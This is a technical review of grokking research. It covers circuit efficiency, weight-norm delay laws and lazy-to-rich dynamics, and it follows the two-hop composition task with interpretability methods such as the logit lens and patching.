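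Varma and colleagues tested the two conditions, a smaller parameter norm for the same outputs and slower learning, in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. One table was correct everywhere and the other only on the training examples. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. Test loss fell late when the first table needed a smaller norm than the second but was slower to strengthen. It never fell when the first table needed a larger norm, and there was no delay when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

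The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient, meaning which one needs less norm for a given score. A memorising circuit has to store every extra example, so the norm it needs grows with the training set. A generalising circuit already covers the new examples and needs no more norm. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Below that size, memorising is more efficient and the network should not grok, however long it trains. The critical size depends only on the circuits' relative efficiency, so changing the strength of weight decay should not change it.

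To test the first part, Varma and colleagues measured each circuit separately on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorise, and others on large training sets, so that they relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not. Results varied a lot between seeds, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

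They also used the theory to predict an effect that nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. If a grokked network continues training on a subset of its data smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorising. In their experiments, test accuracy dropped from near 100% to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They ran further checks on nine other tasks. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but here the network saw only some of its old ones. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because it would not be expected if grokking simply found a better solution and stayed there.

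They also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs (12–16% of the table), at least six showed it clearly, one of them at 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, because the theory would also have allowed one circuit to dominate completely, and some of those runs might have generalised fully with more time.

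Efficiency measures performance only on the training set. A circuit therefore gains no advantage from also working on a different kind of input, and may be at a disadvantage if that ability needs extra weights. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two-hop questions by counting the facts each circuit must store.

### From lazy training to feature learning

Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalising circuit takes longer to learn. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an answer that does not involve weight decay. A network can sometimes fit its training data by changing its weights only very slightly. Its output is then close to a linear function of the change:

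f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the initial weights, and the gradient ∇f measures how the output responds to each weight. In this regime, called lazy training, the network only recombines features it had by chance at the start. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits the training set but fails on the test set. In rich training, or feature learning, the features change, and test performance can improve.

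Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a simple case, a two-layer network that learns to square the component of its input along one hidden direction. With D input dimensions, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between these two amounts and feature learning starts late.

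Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant lengthened the delay before generalisation, and reducing the constant eliminated it. With a large constant, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Adjusting the output scale alone also eliminated grokking in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer. Large initial weights make training lazy too, which would explain why they cause grokking in Omnigrok.

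*Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear networks first, goes further and describes a grokking network as a badly initialised lazy network. It recommends removing the delay by shrinking the initial weights or the inputs, or by scaling up the targets. On this view the late solution is not special, which is consistent with the close match Manning-Coe and colleagues found between grokked and steadily trained networks.

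The lazy-to-rich and norm-based theories are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives two phases in one analysis. The network first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the training data towards one with a smaller norm.

### A formula for the delay

In March 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tried to turn the slow phase into a prediction:

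delay = Θ( (1/γ) · log( ‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖² ) )

The delay is the time between fitting the training set and generalising. θ_mem and θ_post are the weights at the start and end of the delay, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm of the weights shrinks. For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times weight decay, ηλ. Θ means "equal up to a constant factor".

Once the network fits its training data, the loss has almost no gradient, and weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the squared norm shrinks exponentially. If the generalising solution has a smaller norm than the memorising one, the time to reach it is the logarithm of the ratio of their squared norms, divided by the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. A matching lower bound shows that no method that shrinks weights in this way can reach it much faster.

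Strictly, the squared norm shrinks at a rate of 2ηλ, because squaring doubles the exponent. Θ notation omits this factor of two, but it affects numerical predictions. Truong and colleagues state a fitted rate of about 0.0014, but the delays they list as predictions for different moduli match a rate of 0.002, which is 2ηλ.

They compared the law with 293 runs, mostly one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 from half the table. The squared norm did fall almost perfectly exponentially after memorisation, from about 3,900 to about 300. The rest of the fit is looser than their summary suggests:

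- For weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay. Including the norm ratio, which is what distinguishes this law from a simple inverse rule, made the match slightly worse.
- Generalisation time multiplied by learning rate should be roughly constant. It rose sixfold, from 1.7 to 10.0, as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.
- Between modulus 53 and modulus 127, the delay fell by a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay fell by a factor of 1.7.
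- Multiplication modulo 97 had about 3.5 times the delay of addition. The norm ratios account for an increase of about 20%.

Over 60 seeds at a single setting, the law's predicted delay was off by an average of 34.6% and was nearly always too long. The delays themselves varied by only about 19% from seed to seed, so the average of earlier runs would have been a better forecast.

Two months later, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, changed the baseline rate to 2ηλ and added a correction factor κ, which they measure for each architecture:

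delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation, and V* is the squared norm at which test accuracy jumps. For one-layer transformers κ was about 0.24, so the norm shrinks about a quarter as fast under AdamW as under plain gradient descent. The March paper had reported that AdamW was 41% faster. The result reversed because the baseline was doubled and the new curve fit ignores the floor at which the norm levels off. After calibration at one setting, the revised formula predicted the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays to within 17.7% on average, over a 41-fold range. This is a much better test than the first, but the error was still 67% for modulus 53.

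The revised theory also fixes a gap in the derivation. Shrinking all the weights in proportion barely changes which answer scores highest, so a falling norm can't produce generalisation by itself. The direction of the weights must also change, and in these networks it had turned by about 47° when they grokked. When Truong and colleagues froze the norm or switched off weight decay after memorisation, the direction turned by only 10–13° and none of the six runs grokked, while all three normal runs did.

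### Does the norm cause the delay?

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called the causal role of the weight norm unclear because most of the evidence was correlational. Truong, Doan and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). They first trained an MLP on addition modulo 59 without constraining its weight norm, and found that it grokked when the norm had fallen to about 55, with little variation. They then repeated the training but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

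| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × | 27,925 |

The network did not need to reach any particular weight norm to grok, but a larger norm made grokking much slower. The time to grok grew roughly exponentially with the norm, for norms up to about 1.25 times the usual value. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely altered this time by no more than about 15%.

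This conflicts with the March paper's theorem that grokking requires the norm to fall, because here the norm was constant and generalisation still came late. Truong and colleagues suggest that earlier runs with a frozen norm would have grokked eventually. That is possible, but those runs had norms more than twice the usual value, far outside the range tested here.

Layer normalisation limits how far the result applies, because the weights before it can grow without changing the output. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalisation, holding the norm of the final layer high delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the exponential pattern returned and was about twice as steep. Most transformers outside these experiments use some form of normalisation, so the law probably has little bearing on their total weight norm.

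### Grokking without weight decay

Both the efficiency theory and the delay law rely on weight decay, yet Power and colleagues' best-known run had none. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found the same with the Adam optimiser, and argues that this contradicts Nanda and colleagues' account of a cleanup phase in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for its mathematical model that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, though weight decay may change the delay or determine whether the network can reach a given test score.

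Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, never grokked without some form of regularisation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five networks trained with Adam on addition modulo 31 without weight decay generalised within 15,000 epochs, while all those with moderate weight decay did. Such failures show only that the networks did not grok during the training run, and softmax collapse can stop learning before grokking occurs. Weight decay is clearly not necessary in general, but in many standard set-ups little grokking happens without it.

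Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay falls but doesn't always disappear. The idea has some theoretical support for the usual cross-entropy loss, because after fitting the data, gradient descent tends to turn the weights towards the direction that gives the correct answer's score the largest lead over the others for a given weight norm. This is close to the definition of efficiency. The norm can grow without contradicting the explanation, since efficiency concerns scores per unit of norm. But Kumar and colleagues used squared error, where this argument does not apply, and their lazy-to-rich explanation accounts for those cases better.

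Defenders of norm-based theories have narrowed their claim. Truong and colleagues now say the norm controls the delay only where it sets the scale of the network's output. They acknowledge experiments in which regularising for sparsity or low rank produced grokking while the norm grew, and others in which a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm.

### Grokking in linear models

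Linear models raise a different problem, because they can grok without having two competing circuits. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct value of w₂ is 0, and x₂ happens to be 0 in every training example. The model can fit the training set perfectly with w₂ at its initial value, say 10, but it will be wrong on test examples where x₂ isn't 0. Nothing in the training data corrects w₂, but weight decay shrinks it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, w₂ takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 0.1. Test error stays high for much of that time and then drops.

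*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* proves the general version of this for linear models, where the slow part of the test error comes entirely from directions that the training data leave free. The waiting time is a logarithm divided by ηλ, the same form as the delay law, so a good fit to that law is not evidence of competition between circuits. In real networks, *Grokking Can Be Steered* estimated the size of the weights in such free directions early in training. These weights were smaller in the runs that grokked than in those without weight decay, but no common cut-off across training methods predicted which networks would grok.

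Varma and colleagues' theory is compatible with this objection, because they claim that their conditions are sufficient for grokking, not necessary. They also say that a sharp transition depends on there being no circuits intermediate between memorising and generalising ones. That condition is plausible for modular addition but fails in a linear model, where the unwanted weight can take any value as it shrinks to zero. The evidence for two competing circuits in modular addition has to come from the edits inside the network and from ungrokking, because a model with two weights and a gap in its data can also produce a late rise in test accuracy.

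## Building a two-hop dataset and training on it

The two-hop task that Wang and colleagues designed requires a network to store facts as well as learn a rule, whereas modular addition requires only a rule. They generate the facts at random, so they control exactly which ones the training examples combine. Many later studies reuse this design, often with the same numbers.

### Generating the facts

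The facts form a graph in which entities are connected by arrows, each labelled with a relation. The standard version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity gets 20 different relations at random, and each points to a random entity. Each arrow is one atomic fact (h, r1, b), so there are 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts.

Every entity and relation is a single token with no meaning of its own, so the model can't use word meanings to narrow down the answer, as it could in ordinary text by guessing that a question about someone's birth has a year as its answer. The last relation narrows the answer only to the entities at the ends of about 200 arrows, so a guess based on it would be right about 0.5% of the time.

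Wang and colleagues put a random 95% of the atomic facts (38,000) in the ID group and the other 5% (2,000) in the OOD group. They split the facts, not the entities, so the same entities and relations occur in both groups.

A two-hop fact (h, r1, r2, t) follows two arrows in a row. The network reads h, r1 and r2 and must output t without seeing the bridge entity b. Each of the 40,000 arrows ends at an entity with 20 arrows of its own, which makes 800,000 two-hop facts. Both hops are ID facts in about 722,000 of them (95% × 95%). The training set contains all 40,000 atomic facts and a random sample of these 722,000 two-hop facts.

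The ratio φ, the number of two-hop training facts divided by the number of ID atomic facts, sets the size of the sample. At φ = 7.2, the sample has 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 chains, about 38% of those available. Training on every ID chain gives the maximum, φ = 19. The table shows the ratios that Wang and colleagues used for this task.

| φ | Two-hop training facts | Share of possible ID chains | ID chains left for testing |
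|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 516,800 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 448,400 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 380,000 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 243,200 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 38,000 |

Training combines only ID facts, so it also uses them more often than OOD facts. At φ = 7.2, one pass through the training set uses an average ID fact about 15 times: once alone, 7.2 times as a first hop and 7.2 times as a second hop. It uses an OOD fact once. The network still learns both kinds almost perfectly.

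### Four test sets

Wang and colleagues tested chains of two ID facts and chains of two OOD facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added the two mixed cases and gave all four the names used here. In each name, the first letter refers to the first hop and the second letter to the second.

| Test set | First hop | Second hop | Approximate number of two-hop facts |
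|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | ID | ID | 448,400 (at φ = 7.2) |
| Test-OI | OOD | ID | 38,000 |
| Test-IO | ID | OOD | 38,000 |
| Test-OO | OOD | OOD | 2,000 |

Each mixed set contains 5% × 95% of the 800,000 chains, and Test-OO contains 5% × 5%. Test-II contains the ID chains not used for training. Researchers usually test on a sample of about 3,000 chains from each of the larger sets.

Test-OO is too small for that. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,987 questions, close to the expected 2,000. Ye and colleagues list 3,000 for the same design, so their set probably contains repeats, or the number is a mistake. Test-OO is even smaller for smaller graphs. If a graph has 200 entities with 20 relations each, Test-OO has only about 200 questions, so one question changes the score by half a percentage point.

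Test-II is the counterpart of the random test in modular addition. Nearly every question in it combines two facts that each appeared in the same position in training questions, but never together. Because the arrows are random, a given fact has a chance of about e^(−φ) of never appearing as a second hop in training. At φ = 7.2 that is 0.07%, or fewer than 30 of the 38,000 ID facts.

### The training result

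Wang and colleagues used an 8-layer transformer with the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each hidden state has 768 numbers, and the layers contain about 57 million weights, over a hundred times as many as Power and colleagues' network. They trained it with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, in batches of 512 examples.

At φ = 7.2, accuracy on both atomic and two-hop training facts passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, or 23 epochs. Until then, accuracy on Test-II had not risen above 9.2%. It then kept improving and came close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as it took to fit the training facts. Accuracy on Test-OO stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

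The delay roughly matches the time weight decay takes to shrink unused weights. With these settings, each step removes a hundred-thousandth of every weight, so an unused weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve. By the time the network has fitted its training set, it has shrunk by only 13%. After 700,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the weight is left. This is a rough comparison, since many of the weights that store memorised answers remain in use for part of that time.

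Ye and colleagues found the same late rise on Test-II at φ = 7.2, as did Zhang and colleagues, so the result does not depend on one group's training run. Reproducing it takes a lot of compute, however. Wang and colleagues' runs took up to 96 hours on a data-centre GPU. Zhang and colleagues trained for 263 hours on four processors, and Ye and colleagues trained for up to three weeks, mainly to see what happened on the other test sets.

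### What speeds up generalisation

The ratio φ has the largest reported effect. When Wang and colleagues raised it on the same graph, accuracy on Test-II rose sooner. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training set, so the delay that defines grokking had almost disappeared. At this ratio, the training set contains 95% of all possible ID chains. A modular addition network trained on most of its table also generalises without much delay.

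The choice of φ therefore depends on the purpose of the experiment. He and colleagues wanted to study the finished circuit, so they used φ = 18 on the same graph to save time. Zhang and colleagues chose φ = 7.2 as a compromise, high enough for the model to succeed on Test-II but low enough to keep the training set manageable.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of φ using Varma and colleagues' idea of circuit efficiency. They use the number of facts a circuit must store as a rough measure of the weights it needs. At φ = 7.2, a memorising circuit must store all 313,600 training facts. A generalising circuit stores only the atomic facts, some of them twice because the two hops use different layers, for a total of at most 80,000. Raising φ to 18 increases the memorising circuit's total to 724,000 but doesn't change the generalising circuit's maximum. The generalising circuit's advantage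 therefore grows from about fourfold to ninefold, and weight decay favours it more strongly.

This count suggests which circuit training should favour, but not how long that takes. At φ = 2, the generalising circuit should already be slightly more efficient. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this ratio in a smaller world, with training chains built from 500 entities with ten relations each. A standard 8-layer transformer reached only 10% on new ID chains by the end of training, compared with 74% at φ = 4. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because they fixed the number of epochs at 3,000 and the larger training set needs about 50% more steps per epoch.

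Wang and colleagues trained the network to predict only the last token of each example, the answer, but language models learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained on every token, accuracy on new ID chains fell from 10% to 4% at φ = 2 and from 74% to 30% at φ = 4. Many of the extra tokens are unpredictable, because any of an entity's relations can follow its name. A model trained in the usual way would therefore probably learn more slowly than Wang and colleagues report.

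Three other settings changed the speed without changing the overall pattern:

- **Weight decay.** At φ = 9, Wang and colleagues found that more weight decay made Test-II accuracy rise sooner and less made it rise later, as in modular addition.
- **Model size.** Larger transformers generalised in fewer steps at φ = 5.4, 9 and 18. Ootani found the opposite in modular addition, where the largest networks took longest, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task and the settings. Ye and colleagues also saw Test-II accuracy rise in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights.
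- **Names of two tokens.** Real names often consist of several tokens that other names share. Wang and colleagues imitated this at φ = 12.6 by giving each entity a first and a last name. The more entities shared a name, the later the network generalised, but it always did so eventually, even when 40 entities shared each first or last name. The network has to carry both parts of the bridge entity's name from the first hop to the second, which may add to the delay.

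### Training without atomic facts

Ye and colleagues tested whether a network has to learn the atomic facts on their own before it can chain them. They trained it on only the two-hop facts, and it still learned to answer Test-II. When they added the ID atomic facts, it learned to do this much earlier. Neither run included the OOD facts, so these can't explain the difference.

Without atomic facts, the training data never directly show which b a given h and r1 lead to. The network can only infer that two pairs of h and r1 lead to the same b, because they give the same answers when the same relation follows. Suppose that in training "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" give matching answers when followed by "born in", and also when followed by "employer". The network can then treat the two pairs as interchangeable. If the training data include "Barack, wife, brother" but not "Malia, mother, brother",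 it can answer the second from the first.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of inference directly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They also trained 8-layer transformers on two-hop questions without atomic facts, but replaced the graph with two random tables. The first table maps two tokens to a hidden bridge, and the second maps the bridge and a third token to the answer. For each test question, they counted the shared contexts that supported the substitution needed to answer it.

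One shared context is logically enough to answer a test question, but these networks needed repeated evidence. With 50 tokens, 5,000 training examples gave every ordinary test question at least one shared context, yet the networks needed about 20,000 to reach full accuracy soon after fitting the training set. In a longer run with 10,000 examples, accuracy improved early on questions with many shared contexts, while questions with few lagged behind even after extensive training.

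The same calculation for Wang and colleagues' graph suggests another reason φ matters so much. Two beginnings that lead to the same bridge entity share an average of φ²/19 relations in training. The average is 2.7 at φ = 7.2 and 17 at φ = 18, so this evidence grows more than sixfold when φ grows by a factor of 2.5.

Atomic facts provide a more direct route because they name the bridge, b. Ye and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the order in which a transformer reads its input. After h and r1, the model has not yet processed any second relation, so its hidden state is the same for an atomic fact and a two-hop fact that begins the same way. Training on atomic facts pushes this state towards identifying b, which the second hop can then use.

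They supported this explanation by removing some of the ID atomic facts while keeping the two-hop facts that used them. The network learned to answer the missing atomic facts correctly at about the time it began to answer Test-II. It had inferred them from the two-hop facts, although the task seems to require inferring two-hop facts from atomic ones.

### Is it the distribution or the size of the data?

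Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities while holding φ at 9 to separate the effect of φ from that of the amount of data. The gap between the training and test curves stayed about the same. They concluded that grokking depends on a critical data distribution, not on the critical data size that earlier work had proposed.

They measured this gap in epochs. An epoch takes twice as many steps when the dataset is twice as large, so a larger world still needs proportionally more computation. This may explain an apparent exception in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, where Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a modified training format at φ = 12.6 and found that the network learned much more slowly with 2,000 entities than with 200. They attribute this to the smaller graph being denser, since each of its entities has every available relation. But they trained both networks for the same number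 of steps, so the one with the larger graph made only about a tenth as many passes through its data, and the comparison can't separate the effect of density from that of training time.

The conflict with earlier work is also smaller than it seems. A modular addition table has a fixed size, so adding training examples also increases the share of the table that the network sees. Those experiments therefore could not separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of that share. Circuit efficiency is compatible with both results, because doubling the number of entities at fixed φ doubles the capacity each circuit needs and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

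The experiment also doesn't show which aspect of the distribution matters. On a fixed graph, raising φ increases the number of training examples, the share of ID chains among them, and the average number of times each fact appears as a second hop, which equals φ. Adding entities while holding φ constant rules out only the number of examples as the explanation.

Ye and colleagues found evidence for the role of second hops within a single run, where φ and the dataset size were the same for every question. At a checkpoint early in generalisation, accuracy was higher on questions whose second fact had appeared more often as a second hop in training. This is a correlation, however. How often a fact appears as a second hop depends partly on the random choice of training chains and partly on the number of arrows that lead to the bridge entity. When more arrows lead to it, that entity also appears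 more often in training as the answer to atomic questions.

Chang and colleagues measured how many training examples a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 epochs of fitting the training set. This number grew as n^2.26, where n is the number of tokens, and the exponent barely changed between GPT-2 models of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. The number of single facts grows as n² and the number of possible chains as n³, so doubling n raises the number of examples needed per fact by about 20% and lowers the share of chains needed by about 40%. Examples per fact, which φ measures, is therefore a better guide than the share of chains to how much training data is needed, although it is not constant.

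Their theory also suggests why size matters in their tables but not in Wang and colleagues' graph. If a network needs k shared contexts to treat two beginnings as interchangeable, the number of training examples required grows as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

In the tables, a larger n gives each bridge more possible continuations. Two beginnings with a fixed number of examples each are less likely to share a continuation, so each fact needs more examples. Wang and colleagues kept 20 relations per entity at every size, so the expected number of shared relations stays at φ²/19 however many entities they add. The comparison is not exact, because their networks also trained on atomic facts, but it suggests that a fixed φ would no longer be enough if entities in a larger world also had more relations.

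## Locating the two-hop circuit inside the model

A high score on Test-II shows that a network can answer chains it has never seen, but not how it does so. Three groups have examined 8-layer networks trained on this graph, and all three focus on the hidden state at layer 5 in the r1 column. Their two basic tools are the logit lens, which reads a hidden state as a word, and causal tracing, which measures what that state affects.

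### Reading a hidden state

An example question is "Barack, wife, born in", with the answer 1964. (The real tokens have no meaning, but names are easier to follow.) The hidden states form a grid with three columns, one per token, and nine rows, numbered as layers 0 to 8. Layer 0 holds the input embeddings, and the model outputs the answer at layer 8 in the "born in" column. The "wife" column receives information from "Barack" but not from "born in", so if the network computes that Barack's wife is Michelle, that column is the natural place to look for a representation of Michelle.

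The logit lens passes a hidden state h from any layer through the output layer, as if the network stopped there:

logit lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(h) )

Here norm is the network's final normalisation, and W_U is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token. If "Michelle" gets the highest score, the bridge entity can be read from that hidden state.

The formula assumes that layer 5 represents an entity in the same direction as the last layer does, which is often wrong. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the readings are biased towards some tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail completely on some language models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that estimates how small changes at that layer affect the output, averaged over many texts. *Understanding AI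 from the Inside* reports that it works best in intermediate layers, roughly 38–92% of the way up in Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three groups used the plain logit lens.

*PatchLens* (2026) explains that even an accurate logit lens reading shows what information a hidden state contains, not what the network does with it.

### Measuring what a state affects

Causal tracing is a form of patching. Wang and colleagues do it in three steps. To test whether the layer 5 state in the "wife" column affects the answer:

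1. Normal run: give the network "Barack, wife, born in" and record every hidden state. The answer is 1964.
2. Perturbed run: swap the token in the column of interest for another of the same type that changes the answer. "Barack, mother, born in" gives 1942. Record the hidden states again.
3. Intervention: repeat the normal run, but replace the layer 5 state in the "wife" column with the one from the perturbed run. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the answer is still 1964.

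The causal strength of the connection is the share of questions whose answer changes, from 0 to 1. Any change counts, even to an answer that makes no sense, so a strength near 1 shows that the state affects the answer but not that it represents Michelle.

### The circuit

Wang and colleagues traced 300 training questions in a network trained at φ = 9. They measured the effect of every state in layers 1 to 7 on the answer, then reduced the picture to layers 0, 5 and 8, which hold nine states. At layer 8, the h and r1 columns have no path to the answer. At layer 5, the h column had little effect once the network had grokked. That leaves six states:

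| | Barack (h) | wife (r1) | born in (r2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | | | 1964 (t) |
| Layer 5 | | Michelle (b) | born in (r2) |
| Layer 0 | Barack | wife | born in |

The first five layers look up the first fact and put the bridge entity in the r1 column, while the r2 column only carries the second relation forward. Changing h or r1 did not affect the r2 column's state at layer 5, so no relevant information had passed between the two columns by then. The last three layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the second fact.

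Zhang and colleagues found the same division in a network they trained themselves at φ = 7.2. In the r2 column, the logit lens probability of the second relation starts to fall at layer 6, while the answer's probability rises. They also blocked attention from the r2 column to the r1 column, three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking layers 6–8 cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, but blocking lower layers had almost no effect. The blocking experiment is good evidence for the circuit because it shows, without relying on the lens, where the bridge entity moves from the r1 column to the r2 column.

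### What grokking adds

The network answers its training questions correctly from the end of memorisation onwards, so Wang and colleagues could trace the same questions throughout grokking. The layer 5 state in the r1 column had very little effect on the answer at first and a large effect by the end. The second relation also became much easier to read at layer 5 in its own column, as measured by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the relation's position in the lens's ranking).

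The bridge entity was already easy to read at the start, as expected, because the atomic question "Barack, wife" trains the network to output "Michelle" in the same column.

Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking mainly builds the second hop. Before grokking, the network probably links the combination of h, r1 and r2 directly to the answer. Zhang and colleagues' readings at step 3,000, while their network was still memorising, fit this. The answer already had a substantial probability, but the bridge entity had not clearly formed.

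With two-token names, part of the first hop also develops late. The logit lens can only find the first name, so Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict the last name from the layer 5 state. The probe's accuracy rose during grokking and reached 100%.

### Counting the facts each circuit stores

Wang and colleagues explain why weight decay favours the generalising circuit by counting stored facts. The circuit's layout allows a more exact count.

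The lower layers hold all 40,000 atomic facts. The upper layers need only the facts that appear as second hops in training, which are at most the 38,000 ID facts. This lowers the circuit's limit from 80,000 facts to 78,000:

memorising circuit = 40,000 + 38,000 × φ

generalising circuit ≤ 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000

| φ | Two-hop training facts | Memorising circuit | Generalising circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
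| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | at most 78,000 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | at most 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | at most 78,000 | 9.3 |

At φ = 3.6, roughly 1,000 ID facts never appear as a second hop, so the circuit needs about 77,000. At the higher ratios, almost all ID facts appear as a second hop.

Each two-hop training fact uses only one second-hop fact, so the upper copy never holds more facts than the list of chains it replaces. At every φ, the generalising circuit is therefore at least as efficient by this count as storing that list, so the count can't be used to find a threshold for φ.

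This explanation also assumes that storing any fact places the same demand on the weights. That demand may differ between a memorised chain, which depends on three tokens, and an atomic fact, which depends on two. The generalising circuit also needs machinery to carry r2 forward and to make the bridge entity usable by the upper layers. Wang and colleagues argue that this overhead becomes negligible as the number of facts grows, which is plausible. Their finding that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking supports the explanation only weakly, because other theories based on weight size predict the same.

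### A readable entity may not be in use

Ye and colleagues tested how well a logit lens reading indicates reasoning. At three stages of training, they read the layer 5 state in the r1 column and checked whether the top token was the correct bridge entity. The table separates questions by whether the first hop is an ID or an OOD fact.

| Stage | ID first hop | OOD first hop |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 92.1% | 67.7% |
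| Answers Test-II | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Also answers Test-OI | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In the memorising stage, the bridge entity was readable through the lens in 92.1% of in-distribution cases, yet the network could answer almost no new two-hop questions. The lens results alone would have suggested that most of the circuit was working.

Ye and colleagues also say that ID and OOD first hops are equally readable in the middle stage, when the network answers Test-II but not yet Test-OI. This is true of their second method (99.9% against 98.6%), which inserts the state into another question and lets the remaining layers process it before decoding, but with the direct reading the gap is 17 percentage points. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the network failed on Test-OI even though most of the bridge entities it needed were readable.

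Conversely, a network can evidently reason through a bridge entity that it can't output. In another run, Ye and colleagues left out all the ID atomic facts but kept the OOD ones and the two-hop training facts. The network at first answered some of the missing atomic questions correctly, so it could output those bridge entities, but it lost this ability while its Test-II accuracy kept rising. A failed reading therefore does not rule the circuit out, which matters for He and colleagues, who use the logit lens to decide whether a network follows the circuit.

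The order in which entities become readable is not conclusive either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in large language models the final answer often becomes readable in the same layer as the bridge entities or earlier. In Llama 3, on four-hop questions, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Those models may not work hop by hop, or the readings may give the wrong order.

### Moving a bridge entity to another question

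Ye and colleagues' cross-query patching is a stricter test than causal tracing because it predicts which new answer should appear. Suppose the network also answers "Charles, mother, birthplace" with "London". Patching copies the layer 5 state from the "wife" column of "Barack, wife, born in" into the "mother" column of the Charles question. If that state stands for Michelle, and the upper layers use it that way, the answer should change to her birthplace, Chicago.

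Chicago isn't the answer to either original question, so the network can't produce it by ignoring the patch or carrying over the old answer. The chance of guessing it is about 0.5%.

While the network was memorising, this patch almost never worked at any layer or position. After the network had generalised, patches succeeded mainly at the r1 position in the middle layers. The failure during memorisation is the most informative result because the lens could already recover the bridge entity in more than 90% of cases. The upper layers therefore had the entity available but did not yet use it to look anything up.

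### Cohesion and alignment

Ye and colleagues suggest that the network represents each entity more consistently as training proceeds. "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" both lead to Michelle, but they produce quite different layer 5 states early in training and similar ones later.

They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each bridge entity b, let c_b be the average of the states that ID first hops produce. Then:

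ID cohesion = average of cos(h, c_b) over states h from ID first hops

OOD alignment = average of cos(h, c_b) over states h from OOD first hops

Both scores are averages over all bridge entities. ID cohesion rose along with accuracy on Test-II. OOD alignment rose later, along with accuracy on Test-OI.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because the average is taken over the ID states only. An entity has about 19 ID first hops. If their 19 states were equally long and all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine of 1/√19, or 0.23, with their average, while an unrelated OOD state would score 0. Neither score measures how similar the states of different entities are. If the states for Michelle and Charles also point in nearly the same direction as each other, high cohesion is little evidence that the network can tell them apart.

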